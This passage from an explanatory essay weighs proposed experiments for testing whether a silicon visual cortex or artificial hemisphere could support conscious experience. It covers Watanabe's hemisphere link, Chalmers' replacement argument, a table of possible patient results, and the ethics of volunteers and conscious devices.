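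Watanabe also proposes a simpler version for laboratory animals. Researchers would cut the connection between an animal's two hemispheres and replace it with an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. The animal would have to judge whether images on its left and right matched. If it succeeded with the full link but failed with the filter on, Watanabe would count this as strong evidence for his theory. A more ordinary explanation is that the filter removes useful details, such as the exact timing of spikes. And because both hemispheres would be alive, the experiment couldn't show whether silicon supports experience.

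### The possible results

Chalmers considered trying his own thought experiment, in which a switch swaps a living circuit for an exact silicon copy. He saw no point in it, because "we know what the result will be". He said he would report the same shade of red throughout. He added that he would become even more convinced that organisation determines experience, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute.

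The first of these claims undermines the second, because a report that both sides predict gives neither side a reason to change its view. Switching the visual cortex back to living tissue and asking the person what they remember wouldn't help, because the rest of the brain would have stored the same memories either way.

The result isn't guaranteed if the chip may not be an exact replica. The patient could take tests of how well they respond to what is in front of them and tests of what they say about their experience.

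| Performance | What the patient says | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | "I see normally." | The chip does the cortex's work well enough for these tests. An exact copy guarantees this result, with or without experience. |
| Poor | "Part of the scene has gone." | The chip has failed to copy something the patient needs for vision. Functionalists and biological naturalists can both expect a loss of sight. |
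| Normal | "I see nothing." | The chip supports skilled responses but not reports of seeing, as in blindsight. It isn't an exact copy. |
| Poor | "I see normally." | Something has gone wrong with the patient's judgement of their own sight, as in blindness denial. |

Rosa Cao doubts that silicon could do everything a neuron does. If a chip in a patient's visual cortex passed every test for years, that doubt would matter less for vision, even if the result didn't settle whether the patient had visual experience.

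### Skill without sight

The most interesting result would be a patient with a silicon visual cortex who catches a ball, matches colours and steps around chairs as well as anyone else, but insists that they are blind. Many people would take this as strong evidence that silicon can process visual information but can't support visual experience.

That conclusion would be premature. If the patient's living neurons had received all their usual signals, the patient would have said "I see the ball". The chip must therefore have sent normal signals to the systems that guide movement but different ones to those involved in judgement and speech. A functionalist can say that the chip lacks part of the organisation needed for sight, while a biological naturalist can say that the missing experience changed the signals.

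Engineers could investigate by finding the signals that differ and correcting them without changing the material. If the patient then said their sight had returned, the silicon itself had not prevented the earlier reports of seeing. A determined sceptic could still object that the engineers had restored only the patient's reports of seeing, not the visual experience.

It would be more surprising if the patient went on reporting blindness even though every measurable signal was normal. The living neurons would then be responding to something the engineers had not measured or copied, perhaps an electrical field or a gas such as nitric oxide. This would be an important discovery about how the cortex works. But if engineers added the missing influence to the chip and the patient reported seeing again, people would disagree about the report for the same reasons as before.

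*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) argues that no patient's report could support biological naturalists who expect even a perfect copy to lack experience. But those who think living tissue processes information in ways that machines can't can make testable predictions if they name a biological feature and explain how removing it should change what people see.

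Chips could help with such tests because engineers could change one feature at a time. For example, they might switch off the feedback inside a silicon visual cortex but preserve enough of its output for the patient to keep matching colours. Lamme's theory implies that visual experience would then disappear. If the patient reported losing their sight when the feedback stopped and regaining it when it returned, that would be better evidence about the role of feedback than strokes provide, since a stroke damages many things at once. But it would mainly be evidence about organisation, and it would persuade only people who trusted the reports of someone with a chip.

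Klatzmann and Doerig also argue that anyone who thinks the material matters in itself must doubt blind people who report seeing spots of light with today's visual implants. This seems too strong, because those implants stimulate living visual cortex. A biological naturalist can accept the reports and still doubt that a chip could replace the tissue that produces the experience.

### What the tests would require

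Watanabe's link would have to read and write far more signals than any present implant can. The array that Fernández and colleagues put into a blind participant's visual cortex had 96 electrodes, while about 200 million fibres join the two halves of the human brain. The test might work with a small fraction of those fibres, but nobody knows how small.

The artificial hemisphere is a harder problem. In *Rethinking our consciousness*, a 2022 profile in Research Features, Watanabe suggests taking the wiring from microscope images of a dead person's brain, then setting the connection strengths by training the network on a lifetime's worth of video. If the network needed a body, engineers could give it a virtual one. He thought the hardware could be ready in about a decade if all went well, and that the main challenge would be making the network's activity resemble a mammal's. The profile emphasises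 that the work is still theoretical.

Replacing a healthy hemisphere to answer a scientific question would be hard for a doctor to justify. A volunteer who had already lost the visual cortex on one side would have less to lose, but would still face major surgery and a risk to the working side. Volunteers can normally protect themselves by saying that something is wrong and asking to stop. In Schneider's test, that protection would fail if the chips removed the volunteer's experience without changing what they said.

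The device might need protection as well. If Watanabe's method works, engineers would have built a conscious device, and perhaps trained it for a long time, before connecting it to anyone. Disconnecting it after the test could then harm it. Watanabe also hopes to use the method to upload minds, by joining each living hemisphere to an artificial one and later joining the two artificial hemispheres to each other. Practical Ethics points out that this could leave three conscious beings where there had been one, and that it would be unclear whether the original person had survived. The test avoids that outcome if it uses only one artificial hemisphere and the living one remains.

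Watanabe still defends the approach. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), he argues that scientists should test artificial consciousness by connecting a machine to their own brains and "seeing for ourselves". The University of Tokyo lists two 2025 conference papers from his laboratory on networks built from the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system. In one, the researchers trained the network to reproduce its input, and some of its cells came to respond to movement in a particular direction, as the fly's cells do. This is practice in turning a wiring diagram into a working visual system, which Watanabe would need to do on a far larger scale before he could connect a human brain to one.
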